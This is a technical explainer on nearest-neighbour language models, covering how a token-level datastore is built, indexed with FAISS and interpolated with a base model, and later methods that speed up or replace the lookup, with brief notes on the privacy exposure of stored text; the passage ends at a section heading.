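# Nearest-neighbour language models: combining a language model with a datastore lookup, and what the datastore means for privacy

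## What a nearest-neighbour language model is

A nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, is an ordinary language model with a large searchable store of text attached. The store has one entry for every word position in a collection of documents. Each entry pairs a list of numbers, which represents the text up to that position, with the word that came next. To predict a word, the system searches the store for the positions whose preceding text most resembles the current text, takes the words that followed there, and mixes them into the model's prediction. The k in the name is the number of positions each search returns.

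Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues at Stanford University and Facebook AI Research introduced this approach in *Generalization Through Memorization* (2019). The method needs no further training of the language model, and an engineer can adapt the system to a new kind of text by changing only the datastore.

### From preceding text to a prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives 0.44 to *all*, 0.33 to *the*, 0.15 to *your* and 0.08 to *that*. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. To write text, a program picks a word from the distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

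Models work on tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Pieces are useful because any training text lacks some words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, use the surname Jurafsky as an example. Even if the name never appeared in training, a model can give it a probability as a sequence of smaller known pieces, down to single letters if necessary. Khandelwal and colleagues used whole words for their main benchmark, with a vocabulary of about 250,000, and a vocabulary of 29,000 word pieces for their other collections.

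The model predicts the next token in two steps. First it turns the preceding text, the context, into a vector called the hidden state, which is a fixed-length list of numbers (1,024 of them in the 2019 experiments). Then it scores each token in the vocabulary by multiplying the hidden state, number by number, with a vector it stores for that token and adding up the products. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

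Jurafsky and Martin use the example of predicting the word after "so beautifully" in a sentence about the water of Walden Pond. Suppose the vocabulary contains only *blue*, *clear* and *refrigerator*, and a model scores them 2, 1 and −3. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.05, which add up to 10.16. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005.

In the mid-2010s, most neural language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs, which update a single hidden state word by word. The transformer, now the most widely used design, passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces its own vectors. A kNN-LM can use any of these vectors, though some work better than others.

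### Perplexity

Nearly all the evidence on kNN-LMs comes as perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate perplexity with a language of three words, *red*, *green* and *blue*, and a test text that reads red, red, red, red, blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3. Another model, trained on text full of red, gives *red* 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. It gives the test text a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04096. The fifth root of that is about 0.528, and the inverse of the root is the perplexity, 1.89. On average, the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among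 1.89 equally likely words.

Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple counting models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. The model that used only each word's overall frequency had a perplexity of 962 on held-out articles. Adding the previous word lowered this to 170, and adding the previous two lowered it to 109.

If a language model gives probability 0 to a token that then occurs, its perplexity on the text is infinite. A distribution built from a handful of retrieved neighbours gives 0 to almost the whole vocabulary, so a system evaluated by perplexity cannot use neighbours alone. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, because the measure averages over tokens and different vocabularies split the same text into different numbers of them. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a better perplexity does not guarantee better performance at a task such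 as translation, which has to be tested separately.

### Recognising a context is easier than finishing it

Khandelwal and colleagues started from the two steps above, representing the context and predicting from it, and guessed that the first might be easier. They point out that any English speaker, even one who can't name a Dickens novel, knows that *Dickens is the author of* and *Dickens wrote* call for practically the same next words. If the model's hidden states for the two phrases are close together, one stored sentence in which a title follows *Dickens wrote* is enough to make that title likely after the other phrase. Without the datastore, the model would have had to store the title in its weights during training.

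Their main experiment tested this guess fairly cleanly. They filled the datastore with the same text the model had trained on, so the lookup added no new text, and prediction still improved. That fits the guess but doesn't by itself show why prediction improves.

To build the datastore, a program runs the base model, which is an ordinary language model, once over a text collection. At each position it adds an entry to a table, with the hidden state as the key and the next token as the value. For WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles that became the standard test bed, the datastore has about 103 million entries. If the program processes a document from start to finish, it saves the values in the same order, so the column of values is the document, token by token.

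An example from Khandelwal and colleagues shows how the lookup works. The system has to continue a passage that gives a singer's first operatic role as "Micaela in Bizet's". The base model computes the passage's hidden state, which serves as the query, and a search program returns the closest stored keys. One comes from a sentence about the new operas that Mahler brought to a theatre, and another from a sentence about London premieres. In both, the next word was *Carmen*. A third, about piano music on themes from Bizet, continued with *opera*. Each neighbour adds weight to its own next token, closer neighbours add more, and weights for the same token add up. *Carmen* received a probability of 0.624 in the neighbours' distribution, compared with 0.167 from the base model alone.

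The last step mixes the two distributions in a fixed proportion. On this collection, a weight of one quarter on the neighbours and three quarters on the base model worked best, and it raises the probability of *Carmen* from 0.167 to about 0.28. The system then runs a new query and search for the next token.

### Forerunners

The earliest related method is the cache model, which Kuhn proposed for speech recognition in 1988. A cache model stores recent words and raises their probability, because a word that has appeared once in a document is likely to appear again. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016) gives the example of *tiger*, which makes up 2.8% of Wikipedia's article on tigers and 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole.

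*Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) was motivated by the difficulty of predicting names. The name of a person introduced two paragraphs ago may be the obvious next word, but a recurrent network has to carry it in its hidden state until then, and tends to lose rare names. The paper's model scores each of the last 100 words and can copy one of them. It also scores a learned vector, the sentinel, whose share of the probability goes to the ordinary prediction. The balance between copying and predicting therefore changes from word to word, but the whole model has to be trained together. On the Penn Treebank, a set of *Wall Street Journal* articles, perplexity was 70.9 with the pointer and 80.6 for a comparable network without it. The gain was largest for rare words. The model relied heavily on copying for surnames such as *Rosenthal*, which occurs three times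 in the training text. The paper also introduced the WikiText dataset.

Grave and colleagues' continuous cache needs no training of its own. It saves the hidden state at each recent position in the current text, along with the word that followed. It then compares these states with the current hidden state and mixes the result with the model's prediction in a fixed proportion. It already has the main parts of a kNN-LM. A cache of 2,000 words lowered perplexity from 99.3 to 68.9 on WikiText-2 and from 48.7 to 40.8 on WikiText-103, whose training text is some fifty times larger. The relative gain therefore shrank from about 30% to about 16% as the underlying model saw more data.

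The fixed proportion can also make predictions worse. Grave and colleagues tested their cache on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage from a novel. The cache cut perplexity from 4,088 to 138 on the main passages, more than 83% of which contain the missing word earlier in the text. It worsened perplexity from 94 to 129 on a control set, where the missing word appears earlier in only 14% of passages.

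A cache of this kind covers only the current document, so it doesn't help when that document is short or contains nothing relevant. Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017), in *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, stored the hidden state of every word processed so far, millions of them, and used approximate search to find the nearest 1,024. They trained a model on news and tested it on political commentary with its sentences shuffled, so that the preceding sentences revealed little about the next one. Perplexity was 342.7 for the model alone, 288.5 with a cache of recent words and 191.1 with the unbounded cache. On Wikipedia text in its natural order, the short cache was slightly ahead, at 316.5 against 337.4. These were very small networks trained on two million tokens, so the absolute figures mean little now, but the comparison shows that distant text is worth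 storing when nearby text reveals little about what comes next. The search was also quick, taking 502 seconds for ten million tokens of web text, compared with 668 seconds for a plain cache of 10,000 words.

Khandelwal and colleagues reused the unbounded cache's mixing rule but changed what goes into the store. The continuous and unbounded caches both fill up as the system works through the text it has to predict, whereas a kNN-LM's datastore is built before the first prediction, from a collection that someone chose in advance. The change made sense in 2019 because transformers can learn to copy recent words through self-attention, which lets each position draw directly on earlier ones. When Khandelwal and colleagues added a continuous cache to their transformer, it helped only a little.

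### The difference from retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, also combines a language model with a store of text, but it adds the retrieved text to the model's input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. For each question, their system finds a few chunks whose vectors match the question's, attaches each chunk to the question, and feeds the combined text to a generator, a model with 400 million weights. Using examples of the task, they trained the generator jointly with the part of the retriever that encodes questions.

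A kNN-LM retrieves single next tokens, and these never enter the model's input. They change the probabilities at the output, after the model has done its work. It also searches far more often, once for every token it predicts, whereas the system of 2020 searched once per question. (One of its two variants can weight the retrieved chunks differently from token to token, but each chunk still goes through the generator as text.)

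A generator with a retrieved passage in its input can combine hints in the passage with knowledge stored in its weights. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' model answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved chunk contained the answer. The neighbours in a kNN-LM, by contrast, can only raise the probability of tokens that followed a stored context, and the base model has to supply everything else.

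The meaning of RAG varies across the literature. *Differentially Private Datastore Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Inference* (Abouelenein and Torki, 2026) uses it for the whole family of retrieval methods and sorts them by the stage at which the retrieved material enters. Methods that fuse probabilities, including kNN-LM, fall at the output end. In this report, RAG means only methods that put retrieved passages into the prompt.

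### What the lookup buys and what it exposes

The kNN-LM is still mainly a research method in 2026, probably partly because its datastore is so large. According to *MLP Memory* (2025), the datastore for WikiText-103 takes nearly 500 GB even with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. *MLP Memory* therefore trains a compact network to imitate the lookup, though the training still needs the datastore. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) avoids the datastore by training its network on predictions that a language model makes with retrieved evidence in its context. Other researchers use the kNN-LM as a tool for studying language models. In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026), for instance, the datastore represents episodic memory in a study of how models handle grammar around rare words.

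Khandelwal and colleagues found that the datastore lookup helps most with rare patterns, such as names and facts. *kNNProxy* (2026) summarises later findings that the gains are instead concentrated on frequent tokens, and that the lookup helps less with multi-step reasoning than with tasks that depend on memory.

A datastore built from emails or medical notes keeps those texts token by token and uses them in every prediction, whoever is typing. Abouelenein and Torki call the privacy of such systems an overlooked problem, and in their tests on unprotected datastores, an attacker could infer whether a particular record was included.

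## Building and searching the datastore

To build a datastore, an engineer chooses a text collection, runs the base model over it once, saves a key and a value for every token, trains a search index on a sample of the keys, and stores the keys in compressed form. Each step is simple, but the files are very large, and much of the research since 2021 has tried to shrink them or search them less often.

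The text in the datastore can be the base model's own training text, as in the main experiment of 2019, or text from a field that the training text hardly covers. He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, tried both, using WikiText-103 with a model trained on it and 19 million tokens of English legal text with a model trained on news. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, built one datastore of 610 million tokens from Wikipedia articles, news and reviews, and another of 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Their results show that the text has to suit the use. On Wikipedia articles, the first datastore lowered the perplexity of Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion weights, from 10.63 to 9.74, while the mathematics datastore raised it to 11.33.

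### One entry per token

Treat the collection D as a list of pairs (c, w), one for each position, where w is the token at that position and c is the text before it. Let f be the function that turns a context into a vector, that is, the base model up to some chosen layer. The datastore is then the set of pairs

{ (f(c), w) : (c, w) in D }

with f(c) as the key and w as the value.

The datastore has an entry for each occurrence of a token, so common tokens fill most of it. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) reports 67,141 entries for the token *song* in a WikiText-103 datastore and six for *FreeBSD*.

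A key also depends on how much preceding text the model processes. Khandelwal and colleagues gave every WikiText-103 token at least 1,536 tokens of earlier text, and at least 512 in their other collections. Computing the keys takes a fraction of the compute of one training pass over the same text, because the model's weights don't change. But the keys work only with the model that computed them, so Geng and colleagues, who tested three base models, had to build separate datastores for each.

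### Which hidden state makes the best key

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Self-attention gathers information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Layer normalisation rescales the vector before it enters either part. Several of these vectors could serve as the key, and Khandelwal and colleagues compared those in the last layer. The table gives perplexity on the WikiText-103 validation set, with 1,024 neighbours and the interpolation weight tuned for each choice of key.

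| Vector used as key | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No datastore | 17.96 |
| Output of the last layer | 17.07 |
| Output of the last layer, normalised | 17.01 |
| Input to self-attention, before normalisation | 17.14 |
| Input to self-attention, after normalisation | 16.76 |
| Input to the feed-forward network, before normalisation | 17.06 |
| Input to the feed-forward network, after normalisation | 16.06 |

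Every choice of vector helped, but the best one helped about twice as much as most of the others. Much of the difference came from normalisation, because the same vector before normalisation gave a perplexity of 17.06. Vectors from the second-to-last layer showed a similar pattern, with slightly worse results.

Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, repeated part of the comparison with a model they had trained on word pieces. Its perplexity fell from 21.75 to 19.17 when the key was the input to the last feed-forward network, and to 20.73 when the key was that network's output. The output may help less because the base model already predicts from that vector. Nishida and colleagues still used the input as their key in 2025.

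The builder also has to choose a measure of distance. Khandelwal and colleagues used the squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the query and the key. In their early tests it worked better than the inner product, which the base model uses to score each token against the hidden state. Xu and colleagues found little difference between the two, with perplexities of 19.17 and 19.10.

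### How the index finds neighbours

A direct search would compare the query with all 103 million keys of 1,024 numbers each, requiring about 105 billion subtractions for every predicted token. Khandelwal and colleagues avoided this with FAISS, an open-source library for searching large sets of vectors. FAISS reduces the work by comparing the query with only some of the keys and by storing each key as a short code.

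The program first draws a random sample of 1 million keys and groups them into 4,096 clusters. It keeps the centre of each cluster, called a centroid. It then files every key in the datastore under its nearest centroid. If the clusters were equal in size, each would hold about 25,000 keys.

Filing the keys doesn't make them smaller, so the program also compresses them by product quantisation. In the usual setting, it splits each key's 1,024 numbers into 64 pieces of 16 and uses the sample to learn 256 typical versions of each piece. For every key, it then saves only which version is closest to each piece. One byte is enough to identify one of 256 versions, so the whole key takes 64 bytes.

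When a query arrives, the program compares it with the 4,096 centroids and searches the 32 nearest clusters. These hold about 800,000 keys, less than 1% of the datastore. The program estimates the distance to each key from its code, which takes 64 table lookups and a sum per key, and returns the 1,024 closest keys.

Khandelwal and colleagues built this index for WikiText-103 in about two hours on one CPU. Running the 250,000-token validation set took about 25 minutes. Nishida and colleagues kept the same numbers of centroids, probed clusters and bytes for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model whose keys have 1,600 dimensions. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* still used FAISS for search in 2026.

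The search can miss a close neighbour in a cluster that the program doesn't open, and the distances it computes from the codes are only estimates. Khandelwal and colleagues corrected the distances by fetching the full keys of the 1,024 neighbours, which lowered validation perplexity from 16.5 to 16.06. Junxian He and colleagues found this impractical when the full keys were on disk, because the system handled less than one token per second. They used the estimated distances instead, which raised test perplexity from 16.12 to 16.65 but let the system process 277 tokens per second.

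The loss from approximation varies. Xu and colleagues got slightly better perplexity from approximate search than from exact search, perhaps because approximation keeps the lookup from overfitting its stored text. Nishida and colleagues found that compressed keys lie farther from their originals for rare tokens. Where this error was large, the lookup tended to give the right token less probability than the base model did. The correlation is weak, about −0.2, so compression explains only a small part of the lookup's trouble with rare words.

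### The size of the files

The WikiText-103 collection that Xu and colleagues used has a little over 150 million tokens when split into word pieces. Each key has 1,024 numbers, stored at 2 bytes each (half precision). The keys therefore take about 150 million × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or 307 billion bytes, close to the 300 GB they report. When the collection is split into whole words, it has 103 million tokens and its keys take about 200 GB. Storing each number in 4 bytes would double these sizes, which helps explain why published sizes for the same collection differ so much.

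With 64-byte codes, the keys for 150 million tokens take 9.6 GB, 32 times less than they would uncompressed. Each value is a token from a vocabulary of 33,000, which fits in 2 bytes, so the values take only about 0.3 GB. They need no compression, so anyone who obtains the file can read the text.

Larger base models produce longer keys. The models in Geng and colleagues' tests have keys of 4,096 numbers, so storing uncompressed keys for 610 million tokens would take about 5 TB at half precision. Their finished datastore takes 44 GB, or about 72 bytes per token, which would match a 64-byte code plus an 8-byte entry number. Each byte of that code would summarise 64 numbers, compared with 16 in the 2019 system.

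A compressed datastore of this size therefore fits in a single server's memory. Lookup speed is the harder problem. Junxian He and colleagues measured 3,847 tokens per second for the base model alone on one graphics card, and 277 with the lookup running on 32 CPU cores.

### Shorter keys, fewer entries and skipped lookups

Junxian He and colleagues tried three ways to recover the lost speed. The simplest was to shorten the keys with principal component analysis, which represents vectors with fewer numbers while keeping as much of their variation as possible. Cutting the WikiText-103 keys from 1,024 numbers to 512 made the system 3.6 times faster and slightly improved perplexity. Below 256 numbers the predictions got clearly worse, and below 128 the datastore no longer helped.

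Another way was to remove entries. He and colleagues clustered the keys of each common word and kept only the centres, which left a fifth of the datastore. The result was worse than the base model without any lookup. Deleting entries that rarely appeared among the neighbours of other entries was less harmful, but deleting entries at random was better still. The method that worked best, greedy merging, visits each entry in turn and finds its nearest neighbours. It absorbs a neighbour only if both have the same next token and the neighbour has not already taken part in a merge. The surviving entry carries a count of the entries it stands for, and the prediction multiplies its contribution by that count. (A merged entry may stand for text from several documents, which matters when someone asks for one document to be deleted.)

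Removing entries from the datastore nearly always worsens predictions. When Xu and colleagues deleted random parts of their datastore, perplexity rose almost linearly with the share removed. Keeping only 5% of the entries, about 15 GB of full keys, still improved on the base model.

The remaining method skips some of the lookups. At 61% of positions in the WikiText-103 validation set, the base model gave the correct next word more probability than the neighbours did. A system that could recognise these positions in advance and skip their lookups would be faster and predict better. In work by He and colleagues, a small network predicted, for each token, how much weight to give the lookup. Its inputs were the hidden state, the base model's confidence, and the number of different words that had followed the last few words in the training text. The system then skipped the lookups with the lowest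 predicted weights. The network had to learn from held-out text because the datastore already contains the answers for the training text.

The table shows their test results.

| System | WikiText-103 perplexity | Tokens per second | Legal text perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 18.66 | 3,847 | 106.56 | 27,800 |
| With lookup | 16.65 | 277 | 12.64 | 1,052 |
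| Some lookups skipped (50% and 10%) | 16.67 | 530 | 12.74 | 1,290 |
| Entries merged, 60% left | 16.86 | 446 | 13.33 | 1,451 |
| Keys of 512 numbers | 16.40 | 991 | 11.59 | 3,420 |
| All three | 16.67 | 1,835 | 12.29 | 5,708 |

On WikiText-103 the combined system ran 6.6 times faster than the plain kNN-LM at almost the same perplexity, but it was still less than half as fast as the base model. On legal text, which the base model had never seen, the neighbours' predictions were at least as good as the base model's at 76% of positions, so He and colleagues could drop only a tenth of the lookups. Merging also hurt predictions more there, probably because a smaller datastore has fewer near-duplicates.

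### Following stored text instead of searching again

Neighbours at one position are a good guide to the neighbours at the next. If a stored passage resembles the current text, and the word that followed it is also the word the system has just produced, then the next entry from that passage is probably a good neighbour too, and the program can go straight to it. Alon, Xu and colleagues (2022) used this observation to build RetoMaton, described in *Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling with Automaton-augmented Retrieval*. It stores each key and value with a pointer to the entry that came next in the text.

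Pointers alone can only replay stored passages word for word. RetoMaton therefore groups entries with similar keys into clusters and lets the entries in a cluster share their pointers. In Alon and colleagues' example, the datastore holds two sentences, "The U.S. president is Joe Biden" and "The 46th president of the U.S. is Joseph Robinette Biden". The clusters link these sentences where their contexts are alike, so the system can follow the sentence "The 46th president of the U.S. is Joe Biden", which neither document contains. For WikiText-103 they made 1 million clusters of about 100 entries each. These clusters are separate from the 4,096 in the search index.

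The system begins with a full search and records which clusters the neighbours belong to. Once it has the next token, it selects the entries in those clusters whose value is that token, and follows their pointers to a new set of clusters. It weights the entries there by their distance from the new query, as in an ordinary lookup. When too few clusters are left to follow, it runs another full search, and the threshold for doing so sets the balance between speed and accuracy.

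RetoMaton skipped 81% of the searches on WikiText-103 with no loss of perplexity compared with the plain kNN-LM. When it searched at every token and also used the pointers, perplexity fell from 16.65 to 16.08. With pointers but no clusters, perplexity was 16.12, so the pointers account for most of that gain. The clusters matter mainly when the system skips many searches.

On legal text, RetoMaton lowered perplexity from 12.34 to 10.49, and perplexity rose only gently as the system skipped more searches. When He and colleagues' method skips a lookup, it falls back on the base model, which is poor at legal text, whereas RetoMaton still has neighbours to use. The legal text is also very repetitive. About 62% of the five-word sequences in its validation set also appear in its training text, compared with 21% for WikiText-103. But near-copies turn up in Wikipedia too. In one case RetoMaton followed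 more than 200 tokens of an article about a silent film after a single search, because an article about another 1910 film contained almost the same paragraph.

The time saved depends on the hardware. On a CPU, skipping a search saved almost all the time it would have taken. On a graphics card, searches are faster and following the clusters also takes time, so RetoMaton became faster than the plain kNN-LM only after it skipped about 32% of the searches. RetoMaton does not reduce the storage needed, and Alon and colleagues kept the datastore in main memory during these timings to avoid slow reads from disk.

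### Networks that imitate the lookup

Other researchers use the datastore only to train a network, and then leave it out of the finished system. In *MLP Memory* the network is a plain stack of feed-forward layers. To prepare its training data, a program builds an ordinary datastore and runs a lookup for every position in the text, leaving out the position's own entry. It saves each resulting kNN distribution. The network then learns to produce that distribution directly from the base model's hidden state. Its training loss has two terms:

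0.4 × KL(kNN distribution ‖ network's distribution) + 0.6 × (−log probability of the actual next token)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are identical. The second term is the usual loss for training a language model. Experiments that varied the balance between the two terms showed that both were needed. The best input for the network was a different vector from the best key for a lookup, and came from about 70% of the way up the base model, for example layer 25 of 36.

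With keys of 4,096 numbers, a datastore of 5 billion tokens takes about 40 TB, while the network that replaces it, with 1 billion weights, takes 4 GB. The network produced the first token 5.6 times faster than a kNN-LM over the same text and processed six times as many tokens per second, even though the kNN-LM's keys had been cut to 256 numbers. Its running time does not grow with the size of the datastore it replaces.

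On WikiText-103, a network of 221 million weights lowered the perplexity of GPT-2 large from 15.81 to 11.41, and one of 772 million weights lowered it to 11.25. These gains are hard to compare with those of a real lookup, because the paper's lookup test used a copy of GPT-2 large that had already trained on the collection. In that test, perplexity fell from 10.43 to 9.43. A practical drawback of the trained network is that it has no entry to delete, whereas an engineer can add text to a datastore or remove it in place.

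*Memory Decoder* (2025) replaces the feed-forward stack with a small transformer that reads the text itself and runs beside the base model. The system mixes the two predictions as a kNN-LM would. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the Pile, a mixed collection of text with 207 billion tokens after deduplication. With one key of 4,096 half-precision numbers per token, the keys would fill about 1.7 petabytes. Every position is also a query, so the preparation takes 207 billion searches over 207 billion keys.

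To make this possible, Wei and colleagues reduced each key to 256 numbers before indexing it, and split the clusters among many graphics cards so that each card could search its own part independently. A graph that links nearby centroids directs each query to the right clusters, so the program does not have to compare the query with every centroid. For each position, they saved only the tokens to which the neighbours gave a meaningful probability, about 65 on average. This takes about 250 times less space than storing a probability for each of the 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary.

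The largest of the resulting memory networks has 6.9 billion weights. When Wei and colleagues attached it to Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million weights, the average score on 17 benchmarks rose from 29.86 to 37.34. That is slightly higher than Pythia-12B's 37.24, although the combined model has 39% fewer weights.

A control experiment suggests that the gain comes from imitating the lookup and not just from adding a second model. Wei and colleagues trained two networks of 1.7 billion weights on the same biology text, one in the ordinary way and one to imitate the lookup, and mixed each with the same base model. The base model alone scored 5.39 on a biology benchmark, compared with 13.00 with the ordinary network and 23.21 with the imitating one. The difference was much smaller on a Chinese law benchmark, where the ordinary network gave 29.10 and the imitating one 30.78. The imitating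 network also reproduced more of its training text word for word when prompted with the beginning of a passage, so removing the datastore does not remove the risk of leaks.

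## Turning neighbours into a next-word probability

Once a search returns the k neighbours and their distances, the rest of the prediction is a short calculation. It has three settings (k, the temperature and the interpolation weight), and their best values differ between systems.

### From distances to probabilities

Let d_i be the distance of neighbour i from the query, v_i its stored token, and τ the temperature. Each neighbour receives a weight:

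weight_i = exp(−d_i / τ) ÷ [exp(−d_1 / τ) + … + exp(−d_k / τ)]

This is the softmax again, with negative distances in place of the base model's scores, so the closest neighbours get the largest weights. The kNN distribution adds up the weights of all neighbours that share a token y:

p_kNN(y) = sum of weight_i over the neighbours with v_i = y

A token that no neighbour carries gets 0. The final prediction mixes this with the base model's probability, p_LM:

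p(y) = λ · p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y)

Suppose a search for the passage that ends "Micaela in Bizet's" returned only five neighbours, at the distances below.

| Stored token | Distance | exp(−distance) | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carmen* | 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.446 | 0.329 |
| *opera* | 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.271 | 0.256 |
| *Carmen* | 1.8 | 0.165 | 0.201 | 0.220 |
| *opera* | 3.0 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.121 |
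| *the* | 4.0 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.073 |

At temperature 1 the exponentials add up to 0.824, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. The two *Carmen* entries have a combined weight of about 0.65. If the base model gives *Carmen* a probability of 0.17 and λ is 0.25, the final probability is 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.17, or about 0.29. At temperature 2 the combined weight drops to 0.55 and the final probability to about 0.26.

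The weights depend only on the differences between the distances. If all five neighbours were 10 units farther away, the weights would not change and *Carmen* would still get 0.65. The kNN distribution can therefore give one word a high probability even when the nearest neighbour is a poor match.

Two examples from Khandelwal and colleagues show how much the spread of the weights varies. One passage, about an early New Zealand rugby tour, ends "a significant impact on the". A stored sentence about the same tour received 0.998 of the weight, and the next neighbour shown, about another team, received 0.00012. Another passage describes a mushroom and ends "In age, it". Its leading neighbours received about 0.03 each, and the correct word, *develops*, got a probability of 0.031, still higher than the base model's 0.007.

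### Why the neighbours need the base model

The kNN distribution has infinite perplexity if even one true next token is missing from its neighbours, and Xu and colleagues found infinite perplexity for every version they tried.

The right next token is often missing even from a long list of neighbours. Zhong, Lei and Chen (2022), in *Training Language Models with Memory Augmentation*, measured this on WikiText-103 with a small model of 7 million weights. The nearest neighbour carried the right token at 26% of positions, and at least one of the 1,024 nearest did at 87%. At the other 13%, the kNN distribution alone would have given the right token a probability of 0. Rare tokens are missed more often. Nishida and colleagues found that when the right token had fewer than ten entries in the datastore, the 1,024 neighbours usually didn't include it.

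Mixing in the base model's prediction limits the harm from poor retrieval. If none of the retrieved neighbours has the correct next token, that token's final probability is (1 − λ) times the base model's, so at λ = 0.25 it falls by a quarter. Even if this happened at every token in a text, perplexity would rise only by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33.

Counting models had the same problem with word sequences missing from their training text, and the usual fix was also to mix in another estimate. In *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings*, Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues (2026) analysed a related mixture, which combines the counts for one context with those for contexts of similar meaning. They proved that, with a suitable weight, its worst-case error is at most roughly the smaller of the error of the counts alone and the gap between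 the contexts' true distributions.

### Tuning on held-out text

An engineer chooses the three settings by measuring perplexity on validation text, which must not be in the datastore. Otherwise tuning would give the neighbours nearly all the weight.

Tuning takes little compute because the base model's probabilities and the list of neighbours don't depend on the temperature or on λ, so a program can save them once and recombine them for every setting. For a smaller k, it uses only the top of the saved list. Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this on WikiText-103 in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* The initial pass took hours, and the search for the best weights then took less than five minutes.

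Setting λ = 0 gives back the base model, so a search that includes 0 can't make perplexity on the validation text worse. If the best λ is close to 0, the neighbours are adding almost nothing, either because the datastore holds unsuitable text or because another setting is wrong. The settings should be tuned together because changing one shifts the best values of the others.

### The number of neighbours

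Khandelwal and colleagues found that perplexity on WikiText-103 improved steadily as k rose to 1,024, though eight neighbours were enough to beat the best published result at the time. Most later work has kept 1,024. The table gives validation results from Drozdov and colleagues, who tuned λ separately for each k. The base model's perplexity was 17.96.

| k | Best fixed λ | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
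| 1 | 0.05 | 17.10 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 16.66 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 16.31 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 16.06 |

With a single neighbour, the kNN distribution puts all its probability on one token that is usually wrong, so the best λ is only 0.05. More neighbours make the distribution more reliable, and the best λ rises. But the gains shrink quickly, and going from 64 neighbours to 1,024 gained only 0.25 points.

A longer list of neighbours is more likely to contain the right token, but it also contains more wrong ones, which take some of the weight. Nishida and colleagues found that these effects roughly cancel for rare tokens, so the probability from the neighbours stayed about the same, and below the base model's, whatever the value of k.

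### The temperature

The 2019 formula had no temperature, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1. Nishida and colleagues took the idea of a temperature from a version of the method for machine translation. A low temperature concentrates the weight on the nearest neighbours. At 0.1, *Carmen* would get a probability of 0.99 in the example above. At a very high temperature, distance stops mattering and each token's probability is its share of the neighbour list, here 0.4 for *Carmen*, 0.4 for *opera* and 0.2 for *the*.

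A suitable temperature depends partly on the scale of the model's distances. If another model produced distances ten times as large for the same five neighbours, *Carmen* would get 0.99 at temperature 1, and a temperature of 10 would bring back the original 0.65. Differences in scale probably explain much of the variation in published temperatures. The kNN-LM baselines in *Memory Decoder* used a temperature of 1 for GPT-2 small and medium and 13 for GPT-2 large and XL. Nishida and colleagues tried six temperatures from 0.01 to 1,000 with GPT-2 XL, each ten times the last, and 10 worked best.

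The right temperature also depends on how the index computes distances. Khandelwal and colleagues used squared distances from the full keys for WikiText-103, but unsquared distances from compressed keys for their other collections, so a temperature chosen for one method would be wrong for the other.

Xu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 3 in steps of 0.1. In the original set-up, a temperature of 1 was close to the best value, which had hidden how much the setting matters. In some other set-ups, keeping it at 1 made perplexity up to 3.7% worse.

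A poor temperature can also make a good change look bad. Xu and colleagues first compared two ways of weighting the same neighbours without tuning the temperature. Distances estimated from the compressed keys gave a perplexity of 19.17 with a best λ of 0.271. Exact distances looked worse, with a perplexity of 19.67 and a best λ of 0.176. After they tuned the temperature for each, exact distances did better on the full datastore. The untuned temperature probably caused the low λ, because tuning λ gives less weight to the neighbours when their predictions are overconfident. An engineer who sees the best λ fall after a change to the index should therefore retune the temperature before judging the change.

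Too high a temperature hurts rare tokens most. Their probability moves towards their share of the 1,024 neighbours, which may be only one or two entries. Nishida and colleagues found that, for these tokens, the gap between the base model's probability and the probability from the neighbours widened as the temperature rose.

### The interpolation weight

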